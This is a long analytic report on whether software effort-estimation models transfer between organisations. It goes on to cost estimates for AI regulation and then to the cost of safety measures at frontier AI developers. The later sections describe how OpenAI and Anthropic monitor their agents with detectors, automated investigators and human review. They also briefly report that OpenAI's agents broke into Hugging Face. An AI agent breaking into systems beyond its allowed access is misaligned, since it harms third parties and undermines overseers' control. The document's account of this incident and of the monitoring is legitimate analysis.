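Small steps keep one odd project from changing the factor much, but they also make the factor slow to reflect a real change. Suppose the factor is 1.2 and the company's true ratio rises permanently to 1.5, perhaps because it has started requiring more reviews. After ten more recorded projects, the factor has reached only about 1.4. An odd first project distorts the factor more than a later one, because the method uses its ratio as the initial factor and then needs many more projects to dilute it.

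The full method, called Dycom, sorts the outside projects into three groups by productivity, then builds a model and learns a separate factor for each group. It also builds a small model from the company's own records, and the final estimate is a weighted average of all four. Whenever a project finishes, the model that came closest gains weight and the others lose some.

Minku and Yao tested Dycom on five collections of projects, three of them from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which gathers project records from many companies. They gave Dycom the actual effort for only one in ten of the company's own projects and compared it with an ordinary local model of the same type that learned from all of them. The table gives standardised accuracy, where zero is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, and the share of estimates within 25 percent of actual effort.

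| Whose projects | Accuracy, local model | Accuracy, Dycom | Within 25%, local model | Within 25%, Dycom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software company, 1994–98 | 30 | 37 | 23% | 28% |
| NASA, 1980s and 1990s | 33 | 66 | 24% | 29% |
| ISBSG company, after 2000 | 37 | 43 | 24% | 19% |
| ISBSG company, after 2001 | 12 | 38 | 24% | 21% |
| ISBSG company, all dates | 46 | 48 | 22% | 19% |

Dycom had the smaller average error in all five cases, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. It also needed only a tenth of the data, which saves money for a company that finds it expensive to record effort. But fewer than three in ten estimates from either method came within 25 percent of the actual effort, so neither is accurate enough to budget with confidently.

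On two of the ISBSG collections, Dycom also did considerably worse than the local model for long stretches. Minku and Yao think the company had probably changed in some way that didn't show in the one in ten projects Dycom learned from. At the software company in the first row, which had 145 projects, Dycom still learned from about 14, more than the ten or fewer that Trendowicz and colleagues found companies typically had data on.

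The factors themselves show how a company's relative productivity changes over time. At the start, the software company in the first row needed about twice the effort of the most productive outside group for the same project, and by the end it needed 1.2 times as much. A manager could use such a trend to check whether a new way of working had raised productivity, but should be cautious because differences in record-keeping can look like differences in productivity, for example if one company records unpaid overtime and another doesn't. The results also depend on how the outside projects are grouped, a problem that Minku and Hou (2017) tried to address by using clustering methods to form the groups.

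### Sixteen-year-old constants that still worked

Kemerer's errors of several hundred percent suggest that nobody should use constants calibrated elsewhere without adjusting them. Menzies and colleagues reported an exception in 2016. They used COCOMO II with the constants its designers had published in 2000, unchanged. The competing methods could all train on local data, namely every other project in the same collection as the one being estimated.

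One competing method kept the COCOMO formula but refitted two of its constants to the local projects. A regression tree sorted the projects into groups by their features and averaged the effort within each group. The nearest-project method used the effort of the most similar project as its estimate, and the last method was a standard linear regression that other researchers had proposed as a baseline. The table gives each method's median error as a percentage of the error from random guessing, so lower is better.

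| Projects | COCOMO II, constants from 2000 | COCOMO II, reset locally | Regression tree | Nearest project | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, up to 2010 | 34 | 41 | 46 | 49 | 90 |
| COCOMO collection, up to 2005 | 13 | 22 | 14 | 22 | 94 |
| NASA, up to 1993 | 15 | 13 | 34 | 33 | 53 |
| Original COCOMO projects, 1970s | 3 | 4 | 13 | 30 | 75 |

The last row isn't a fair test, because data from those projects was used to help set COCOMO II's constants. The other three rows use projects that weren't part of that data, and no method ranked significantly better than unmodified COCOMO II there either. On the newest NASA projects, TEAK, the filter that discards variable branches, had a median error of 87, compared with 38 for COCOMO II.

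COCOMO seems to carry over to other companies because of its many ratings of each project. Among the newest NASA projects, a program of 77,000 lines took 1,830 person-months, while one of 173,000 lines took only 329. The ratings explain much of this difference. The smaller program was very complex, had to use nearly all the available memory, and was built with only basic tools. The larger one had ordinary complexity and memory limits, and better tools. Estimates based on lines of code alone ranked significantly worse than COCOMO II in three of the four collections. Menzies and colleagues conclude that how a company collects its data matters more than which estimation method it uses.

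This seems at first to conflict with Kemerer's findings, but he tested the 1981 version of COCOMO, and the later constants came from a more varied set of 161 projects. These included aerospace and government work similar to NASA's, while the COBOL business systems Kemerer used may have been unlike the projects behind the 1981 model. The newest NASA collection also contains only 17 projects, which left little data for fitting the local methods. A company with 200 well-recorded projects might still improve its estimates considerably by recalibrating the constants.

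Boehm himself is one of the paper's five authors, and the paper limits its advice to projects that COCOMO's 23 attributes can describe. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a calibration can last a decade when the kind of work stays much the same. It doesn't show that a calibration would last when the work changes as fast as programming has since AI agents arrived.

### Language models as estimators

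Newer estimators read a written description of the work, so nobody has to supply a size or a set of ratings. Most of the research uses story points, which software teams assign to tasks to show their relative effort. Story points have no fixed unit, so a five at one company may be a thirteen at another. A neural network trained on some projects did notably worse on others.

*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) had four general-purpose language models estimate tasks from 16 software projects. The models first got only each task's title and description, then also got five example tasks from the same project with the points the team had given them. The table shows the average correlation between the models' estimates and the teams' story points, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

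| Language model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.24 | 0.32 |

An earlier model trained on 80 percent of each project's tasks averaged 0.32. The two best language models outscored it without seeing any local examples, a better result for outside knowledge than most of the older research would suggest. There were exceptions, including one project where the locally trained model scored 0.53 and the best language model scored 0.32 without examples.

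The five examples are a form of calibration that requires very little data, and the choice of examples affects the score. Examples spread from the smallest tasks to the largest raised DeepSeek's score to 0.45, while examples of the most common point values raised it to 0.41. A company with very few records might do well to start with its smallest and largest tasks.

Still, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20 percent of the variation. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a model that doubled every estimate would score just as well. Story points are themselves a team's estimates, so a language model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the team's mistakes and would not show how many hours the work took.

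The test may also understate what current models can do. Shetty and colleagues limited answers to about 20 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, and two of the four models were small, cheap versions. But the task descriptions come from a public dataset that researchers have used for years, so some of the answers could have been in the models' training data.

How good an estimator looks also depends on the measure here. *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025) compared three trained models on the same 16 projects. GPT2SP, an older language model adapted to the task, had the smallest average error, at 1.7 points, but the lowest correlation, at 0.19. The paper's own model had an average error of 3.2 points and a correlation of 0.32. An estimator that predicts two or three points for every task will often be close if most tasks are small, but a manager can't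 use it to identify the large ones.

All of this concerns single tasks, which are far smaller than the projects in the other studies. Errors that average out over 50 routine tasks may not average out in an estimate for one large project.

### What the data leave out

The projects are old. Minku and Yao's collections include a Finnish bank's software from 1985 to 1993, and the newest projects that Menzies and colleagues used date from 2010. Researchers keep reusing the same collections because they are easy to get. Bosu and MacDonell (2019), in *Experience*, checked the quality of 13 widely used collections. When many papers share a collection, a quirk in its records can be mistaken for a finding in all of them.

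Some of the quirks in the data are serious. *A Taxonomy of Data Quality Challenges in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bosu and MacDonell, 2013) describes one large dataset that recorded some projects' size in lines of code and others' in function points, and another whose size and effort figures differed between reports. It also mentions a common suspicion that managers adjust the figures to make a project look better. Bosu and MacDonell's 2019 paper cites a dataset in which 57 percent of the projects counted as outliers by the usual statistical standard, which makes it hard to say what a normal project would be.

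In the ISBSG projects that Minku and Yao used as outside data, the most productive third or so took at most 10 hours per unit of software size, while the least productive took up to 425. Some of this gap must be real, since companies and projects differ. But an error such as a misplaced decimal point would look the same in the data, so a cross-company model has to average over both real differences and errors.

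The companies in the calibration databases are not a fair sample. Shepperd and MacDonell point out that a random sample would give every project an equal chance of selection, and that researchers rarely say which projects they mean to generalise to. Only companies that keep records can contribute them, and a company may refuse if the figures would help a competitor or embarrass it. NASA's contractors were so protective of their records of software failures that researchers negotiated for several years to get even coarse information. The companies in the databases are therefore probably better organised than most, and a model calibrated on them may underestimate costs at a company that has never tracked its hours.

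These studies mostly cover ordinary software for banks, offices and websites, with NASA's programs as the main exception. The teams generally knew what they were building and could tell when they had finished. Even under those conditions, the average error of a model calibrated at other companies ranged from a small fraction of the error from guessing to several times the actual effort, and the studies offer few reliable ways to predict how large the error will be at a given company.

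## Cost estimates made for AI regulation

Before a rule takes effect, officials usually estimate what it will cost the companies it covers, and industry groups often reply that the estimate is too low. Officials face much the same problem as a company that adopts a published cost model, because they have to predict effort at companies whose records they have never seen.

### The Standard Cost Model

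Many of these estimates use the Standard Cost Model. In the version the European Commission (2009) describes, the cost of a rule is a price multiplied by a quantity. The price is the hours an action takes times an hourly labour cost, and the quantity is the number of companies times the number of times each must take that action in a year.

*yearly cost = hours per action × hourly rate × number of companies × actions per year*

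The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025) still includes the model. One line of California's cost forecast for new privacy rules shows how the multiplication works. The rules require some companies to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the policy analyst Will Rinehart reviews the forecast in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
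|---|---|---|
| Hours per company, first year | 120 | Conversations with people in the industry |
| Hourly rate | $56.40 | Wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers |
| Cost per company | $6,768 | 120 × $56.40 |
| Companies | About 26,000 | Implied by the total |
| **Total, middle scenario** | **$177 million** | Multiplication |

The hourly rate is the plain average of three wages ($25.91, $42.67 and $100.61), as if each group did a third of the work. If lawyers did half and the others a quarter each, the cost per company would rise from $6,768 to about $8,100. A company that hired outside consultants at $148 an hour would pay $17,760. The number of companies affects the total cost even more. The state's scenarios ranged from $89 million to $354 million, all with the same cost per company.

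According to Torriti, the model normally uses wages from national statistics. These would be far too low for a frontier developer's staff.

The formula works best for estimating the cost of paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* distinguishes the administrative cost of a rule, such as writing reports, from the substantive cost, such as redesigning a product. An estimate of a weapons filter's administrative cost would include the hours a company spends describing the filter to a regulator, but not the hours it spends building it. A UK government technical annex that uses the formula also leaves out any change in companies' behaviour.

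Officials also need a baseline. Coco, Cavallo and Martelli (2008) separate information companies would collect anyway from information they collect only because of the law. Much of the argument over the EU's AI Act has been about how much of the required work companies were already doing.

### The EU's 17 percent and €400,000

In April 2021, the European Commission published a study it had commissioned on the cost of its proposed AI Act, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The study put the cost of compliance at 17 percent of AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

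The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, soon used the Commission's work to produce much larger totals in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), by the analyst Benjamin Mueller. In the press release, Mueller put the cost to the EU economy at €31 billion over five years, and the cost to a small or mid-sized company with a "high-risk" AI system at up to €400,000.

The research institute CEPS, which led the Commission's study, objected to applying the 17 percent to all AI spending (CEPS, 2021). It pointed out that the main costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total, and that the full 17 percent applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. If companies spend €1 billion on AI, a tenth of it on high-risk systems, applying 17 percent to everything gives €170 million. Applying it only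 to the high-risk systems gives €17 million, or less if the companies already meet some of the requirements.

Most of the €400,000 is the cost of a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its own work). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit, uses a figure of about €330,000 for setting one up. Mueller included this cost, but Commission staff, quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. An EU official also told the news site Tech Monitor that the €400,000 claim was false.

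Both sides could be right about different companies. According to Voss (2022), a paper from the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, the €400,000 cost would take 40 percent of the profit of a company with €10 million in sales and a 10 percent margin. That is a problem for a start-up with no quality system. For a frontier developer with billions in revenue, the cost is trivial whether or not it counts as extra.

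*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeat both figures as upper estimates even after the corrections, without mentioning the assumption that a company starts from nothing. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a different criticism, that the 2021 study calculated only compliance costs and so left out effects such as higher prices for customers and market uncertainty.

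### What compliance might add to a large model

The Future Society's memo is more relevant to frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the strictest version under negotiation in late 2023, would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment in a model. The cost column below adds up the memo's three components.

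| Computing used in training, in operations | Investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, five extra staff spend three months on internal evaluations, which costs €362,500. An outside evaluation adds about €101,000, and documentation and the quality system add €360,000. At 150 hours a month, the internal evaluations take 2,250 person-hours. The memo assumes that these hours increase by a third with each tenfold increase in training compute, which gives about 4,000 hours for the largest model. The percentage is lower further down the table because investment grows 33-fold while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

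Some of the memo's assumptions probably inflate its estimate of compliance costs. It uses San Francisco salaries, including €424,906 a year for the most senior testers, and assumes a 90 percent chance that the largest model will fail its first outside evaluation and need another.

The investment figure has the opposite effect, making compliance look like a smaller share of investment. It includes the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, though a developer can use them for more than one model. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were attributed to GPT-4, the investment would fall to about €147 million and the cost of compliance would rise from 0.22 to 0.7 percent of it, which is still small.

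The Future Society drew on interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, OpenAI's published account of how it tested GPT-4, and compliance costs for products such as cars and medical devices. It excluded safety work that developers already did, including their attempts to make models misbehave, so the memo estimates the costs the law would add rather than the developers' whole alignment tax.

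It also has no line for the tests' computing costs or for delay. If three months of evaluations delayed a release by one week, and the model would have earned €2 million that week after serving costs, the delay would cost more than the highest compliance figure in the table.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 in tokens, which OpenAI paid for. The Future Society allowed about €410,000 for the whole outside evaluation of its largest model, mostly for people's time. Investigating an incident is a different job from evaluating a model before release, and AI agents may have done work in 2026 that people would have done in 2023. Even so, an estimate that counts only salaries and leaves out computing would now miss a large part of the cost.

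The final AI Act has different requirements from the Parliament's draft, and the EU has added a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Estimates of the code's cost and developers' accounts of what they have spent on it are hard to find, so nobody can yet check The Future Society's figures. The news site TechRepublic quotes a claim that some companies are delaying EU launches because they are unsure how to comply. If so, part of the cost is lost sales, which none of these estimates include.

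### The US reporting rule

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report to it every quarter on very large training runs and computing clusters. Each company would then have 30 days to answer questions about its training, security and safety test results. The Federal Register notice (2024) estimates the burden at 5,000 hours a year.

That is the total for all new respondents. The department thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours on each quarterly report. With five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. The notice gives no dollar cost and does not explain how the department estimated the hours, although the department had already sent developers a mandatory survey that January and could have asked them how long it took to answer.

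The hours cover reporting the results of safety tests, not running them. The figure could be lower at a company that did less safety work, because it would have less to report.

Industry groups called the estimate too low. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from CCIA, a trade association of computer and internet companies, argues that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but gives no alternative figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also worried about the burden and asked for annual reports. Rinehart found one specific estimate, from the chief executive of Pundi X, of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that is 3,800 to 5,400 hours, so a single company might spend more time than the department expected from the whole industry. But Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, and its chief executive had no obvious experience of reporting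 on frontier models.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. It rested on an October 2023 executive order that Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as repealed. There is therefore no multi-year record of quarterly reports for checking the 333-hour estimate or the complaints about it.

### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The California Legislature analysed what the bill would cost the state, including the cost of enforcing its whistleblower protections, but the analysis doesn't show how many hours developers would spend on compliance.

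The Standard Cost Model is also hard to apply to SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk and requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. An official could estimate the hours needed for a disclosure, but the hours needed for the underlying safety work depend on what each company decides to do.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and predict how many hours of work it would require of a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. If one person works 1,800 hours a year, the highest estimate is the work of fewer than two people.

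Those numbers were not based on any company's records, and the bill has changed since. The version given to the models in 2025 included regular third-party audits. New York amended the law in 2026 to match California's more closely and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The closer the two laws are, the more of its California paperwork a developer can reuse in New York, so adding up separate state estimates would overstate the total.

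The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that it "will not require many changes" at most AI companies. If he is right, the law adds little cost, because developers already do the work.

Regulators' fees could cost developers more than the paperwork does. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed state commission on frontier AI to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly recovered from the companies it would oversee. If ten developers split $30 million a year equally, each would pay $3 million, about twice The Future Society's highest estimate for one model.

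### Whether the estimates run low or high

Official forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burdens. Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's judgement and had few ways to check an estimate once companies started filling in the forms.

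The better evidence that officials understate costs is that they leave some out. Voss writes that when the Commission assessed its data-protection law, the GDPR, it counted the money companies would save by following one set of rules across Europe, but not the cost of complying with them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave, an effect officials could not have predicted by counting hours spent on forms.

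Rinehart's main evidence is that language models, asked to act as compliance officers, predicted higher costs than the official figures. This is weak support, because the models have never done compliance work and may have learned their numbers from industry complaints. Rinehart also miscalculates the official ten-year cost of California's risk assessments, giving it as $4 billion to $7 billion. The state forecast $207 million for the first year and at most $62 million for each year after that, which comes to at most $765 million over ten years.

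Critics can also inflate a total by counting too many companies. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* uses language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Its estimate of the total cost ranges from billions to low trillions of dollars. At $6 million each, it would take about 167,000 companies to reach $1 trillion. AEI acknowledges that its total includes more companies than the state would probably regulate.

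Complying with a regulation sometimes costs less than expected because technology improves. *Automated Compliance* gives the example of the Clean Power Plan, a US climate rule whose estimated cost fell as renewable energy got cheaper. The Supreme Court blocked the plan before it took effect, so the example compares an early forecast with later ones, not with what power companies paid.

AI could lower the cost of complying with AI laws. Agents can already run many safety tests, and they may soon draft most of a transparency report. The 2,810 hours predicted for New York could then shrink to a few hundred, though developers would also have to pay to run the agents. But if a law required a developer to wait six months before releasing a model's parameters, agents could not shorten the wait.

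## Whether a cost model from one AI developer would work at another

A frontier developer, A, that has built several systems to monitor its AI agents for dangerous behaviour might find from its records that each system takes 10 person-months for the core software, plus half a person-month for each kind of research job it covers. If a second developer, B, wants a similar system for 60 kinds of job, A's formula gives 10 + 60 × 0.5 = 40 person-months.

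B can rely on that figure if four premises are true:

1. A and B mean the same thing by the safety measure and by the hours spent on it.
2. Both can observe the features that drive its cost, such as the number of kinds of job.
3. Each feature affects cost in the same way at both companies, so covering one kind of job takes B half a person-month too.
4. Productivity hasn't changed between the projects A used for calibration and B's project.

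If all four hold, the formula should be about as accurate for B as for A. But modest failures can compound. If B's system includes 25% more work and all of it takes B's staff 50% longer, the project will actually take 40 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 75 person-months.

### Two companies' idea of monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their AI agents, but they organise the work differently. At OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use much more compute. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

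Anthropic uses one system to check agents' actions before they happen. According to IT之家, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another system checks finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

These arrangements would produce different labour records even if the companies were equally careful. If each review takes an hour, Anthropic's reviewers spend 50 person-hours a week. If OpenAI keeps one person from each of its three teams on call around the clock, they are on call for 504 person-hours a week, most of them spent asleep or on other work. OpenAI would report about ten times as many hours as Anthropic if it counted on-call time as safety labour, but might report fewer if it counted only the minutes spent on alerts.

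### Features that outsiders can't see

COCOMO II predicted effort well on later NASA projects largely because each project came with ratings on the same scales. A's formula similarly needs a shared way to count "kinds of job". If A treats all coding experiments as one kind and B lists each programming language separately, B's 60 kinds might be only 25 by A's count. The formula would then give 22.5 person-months instead of 40.

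Outsiders mostly have to guess even a developer's total computing capacity, which is one of the simplest features to define. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it for the five developers that probably had the most at the end of 2025. The estimates for two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, start from a guess that each uses roughly half of its parent company's chips. The age of a codebase and the skill of a safety team are even harder to judge from outside.

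Access to a company's records may not be enough to determine whether a cost model would work there. Much of the evidence that Anthropic showed METR for its autumn assessment, and then redacted, could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

### The same feature at a different price

OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, while Anthropic uses a mixture of Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's. The mix of chips makes little difference to an estimate of total compute. When Epoch AI raised the assumed share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at Anthropic from 20 to 80 percent, its estimate fell by only 15 percent. The mix could matter more to engineers, because a safeguard that reads a model's internal activity has to work with the software that runs the model, and that software may vary by chip. If adapting the safeguard to each extra type of chip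 takes 5 person-months, a company with three types would need 10 more person-months than a company with one.

Security rules can also change how much work it takes to connect a safeguard. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began requiring stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code and cut risky jobs off from the internet. Engineers at a company with rules like these may need longer to connect a monitor to each job. But strict isolation also leaves an agent fewer ways to do harm, so the monitor might have less to check.

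Staff productivity depends partly on how many chips the staff can use. A team with half the compute needs about 76 percent more labour to make the same software progress, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. The formula describes AI research in general, and safety work that needs few chips would be less affected.

The cost also depends on what the developer sells. A company that mainly sells coding agents has to monitor sessions that run for hours and use many tools, while a chatbot company mostly has to check short answers. Half a person-month might be enough to connect a chatbot to a monitoring system but far too little for an agent with access to customers' servers.

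### Productivity that changes within months

Agents are changing the cost of research so quickly that a formula can go out of date before another company can use it. The investor Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that the company's median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. At $150 an hour, eight hours of the researcher's time cost $1,200. A formula based only on person-hours would have missed about 1 percent of the cost of a researcher's day in March and a third of it in August. The top tenth of users spent more than $7,000 a day on inference, nearly six times the cost of their time.

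An agent's hourly cost has also varied between projects, though by much less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April trial in which nine agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour, or less than $5 with training chips included at $2 an hour. The April problem may have needed more chips, but a budget for the August work based on the April rate would still have been about five times the amount needed.

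Developers also use different models internally, and the best ones may not be for sale. In an Anthropic test of how much a model could speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased, had reached about 52-fold, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Another developer couldn't have assumed that its own engineers would get the same help that spring, even if it had copied Anthropic's methods exactly.

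### Why the published figures can't calibrate a formula

The two best-known percentages measure different things. Anthropic's 6 percent is safety research's share of research compute, while OpenAI's 20 percent is an overhead on the inference it monitors. Out of 100 units of research compute, a company could use 6 for safety research and another 6 to monitor 30 units of inference. It would then report 6 percent by Anthropic's measure and 20 percent by OpenAI's, even though both activities use the same amount of compute.

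A ratio from one week also doesn't show how cost changes with scale. Three simple rules fit Anthropic's week in July equally well:

| How safety compute depends on research compute | Safety compute at 100 units of research | Safety compute at 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 6 | 6 |
| It grows with the square root | 6 | 12 |
| It grows in proportion | 6 | 24 |

Epoch AI estimates a roughly fourfold increase in OpenAI's total computing power in a single year, so a forecast for next year could easily be off by a factor of four.

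Data from more companies would help, but there aren't many companies. A formula with a constant and six company-wide features (chips, codebase, security, skill, product mix and use of agents) has seven unknowns. If each of Epoch AI's five developers supplied one figure, countless versions of the formula would fit all five perfectly but predict different figures for a sixth developer. Records of many projects at each company would help estimate the effects of features that vary from project to project, but would hardly help with rules that apply to a whole company.

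Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic gave percentages for its misuse classifiers, whose overhead had fallen sharply. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards took "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delay. It said one training pause had lasted two weeks but gave no person-hours or dollars for the work. Selection can affect individual results too. In one Anthropic study, models proposed a better next research step than the human had in 64 percent of 129 cases, but Tom's Hardware points out that the company had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. A formula calibrated on such figures would probably underestimate the cost of ordinary safety work.

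### Which costs should transfer best

Estimates of compute overhead for a published method should transfer between developers better than estimates of labour or delay, because much of the overhead follows from the method's design. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 54 billion in total. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe adds about 0.0007 percent to that. If another developer's version were a hundred times less efficient, it would still add less than 0.1 percent.

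The later stages are harder to predict, because their overhead depends on what people use the model for. Anthropic's probe passed 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. At a company with many biologists among its customers, the same probe might pass on 15 percent, and an overhead of 1 percent would become almost 3 percent.

The best test would be a safeguard whose cost two developers had each reported, but such a pair is hard to find. The closest match is between Anthropic's misuse classifiers and OpenAI's agent monitoring. Both use detectors that read the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a more thorough system. Their published overheads are roughly 1 and 20 percent. For any safeguard of this design:

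*overhead = cost of the detectors + share of work passed on × relative cost of checking it*

If OpenAI's detectors use almost no compute, its 20 percent overhead could come from passing a fifth of the work to investigators that use as much compute as the work itself. It could also come from passing on 5.5 percent, as Anthropic does, to investigators that use 3.6 times as much. Anthropic's second-stage classifier checks conversations for help with weapons, while OpenAI's investigators review an agent's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's figure reflected internal research, whereas Anthropic's is for customer traffic.

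The twentyfold gap is therefore weak evidence about how well the cost of a single method transfers between developers. But it is a good reason not to apply one developer's percentage to another's system just because the two systems have the same general design. If OpenAI had budgeted with Anthropic's figure, it would have reserved a twentieth of the compute it needed.

| Type of cost | What it mainly depends on | Likely transfer to another developer |
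|---|---|---|
| Compute overhead of a published method | The method's design and the share of work needing closer checks | Good, if the traffic is similar |
| Labour to build the safeguard | Skill, reusable code and use of agents | Poor without local records |
| Labour to connect it to existing systems | The number and variety of systems, and security rules | Very poor |
| Delay | Everything else on the release schedule | Almost none |

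OpenAI's account of the summer shows why integration work is so specific to each company. After the break-in, OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some needed further changes, and many were still paused in mid-August. Another developer could have been given the design of every safeguard and still faced the same kind of review, with a different list of workloads.

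Estimates of delay transfer even less well. In the invented release schedule described earlier, dropping a five-day safety review would bring the release forward by five days, but it would save no time at a company that needs 60 days for launch preparation instead of 50.

### Combining an outside estimate with local records

B can combine A's formula with its own experience. Suppose B has already built two similar systems of about the same size, which took 64 and 100 person-months. The geometric mean of those figures, the square root of 64 × 100, is 80 person-months, while A's formula gave 40. B can average 80 and 40, giving more weight to the source it has better reason to trust.

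B first needs a measure of how far off each source might be. A log standard deviation expresses this as a multiple. B assigns 0.8 to the outside estimate, which means about a two-thirds chance that B's typical cost is within a factor of 2.2 of it (*e* to the power 0.8), or between 18 and 89 person-months. For B's own projects the value is 0.5, so about two-thirds of them should fall within a factor of 1.65 of B's typical cost. The weight of each source is the number of estimates or projects divided by the square of its log standard deviation:

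- Outside estimate: 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56
- Two local projects: 2 ÷ 0.5² = 8
- Local share of the total weight: 8 ÷ 9.56 = 84 percent
- Combined estimate: 40^0.163 × 80^0.837 = about 71 person-months

The table shows how the answer would change with more or fewer local projects, if their geometric mean stayed at 80. The last column gives the range that should contain the cost of B's next project 80 percent of the time.

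| Finished local projects | Weight on local data | Combined estimate | Range for the next project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40 | 12–134 |
| 1 | 72% | 66 | 28–153 |
| 2 | 84% | 71 | 33–153 |
| 5 | 93% | 76 | 38–153 |

The first local project improves the estimate most. After that the range narrows slowly, because B's projects differ from one another and keeping more records does not reduce those differences.

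The result depends on the log standard deviation of 0.8, which is a judgement. Kemerer found that uncalibrated models often overestimated effort by around 550 percent, a factor of 6.5. At 0.8, an overestimate that large should happen only about one time in a hundred, so 0.8 may be too low for a formula from a very different company. At 1.5, the local weight rises to 95 percent and the combined estimate to 77. If B trusted the outside formula too much and used 0.3, the estimate would fall to about 53.

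Old local records also deserve less trust. If B finished both projects before it had AI agents, both records could be wrong in the same direction. Say B thinks this shared error has a log standard deviation of 0.7, or roughly a factor of two. Adding its square to the variance of the local average gives 0.7² + 0.5² ÷ 2 = 0.615. If A's formula comes from recent projects, the local weight falls from 84 to 51 percent, about equal to the weight on A's formula, and the combined estimate is 57 person-months.

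### A shared cost record

Developers have recently exchanged some data about their models. In November 2026, OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic published its own in December, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as responding in kind. Kaplan also notes that labs rarely share such data. Safety costs would be harder to exchange, because a developer can calculate loss by running a test on a model, while recording costs requires many decisions about what to count.

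A useful record would cover each safety project, including the ones the company abandoned:

| What to record | Why another developer needs it |
|---|---|
| What the measure covers and how well it works | A filter that catches half of dangerous requests isn't comparable with one that catches 99.9% |
| The estimate made at the start | It shows how accurate the company's forecasts are |
| Person-hours and agent-hours at each stage | Agents speed up some stages and not others |
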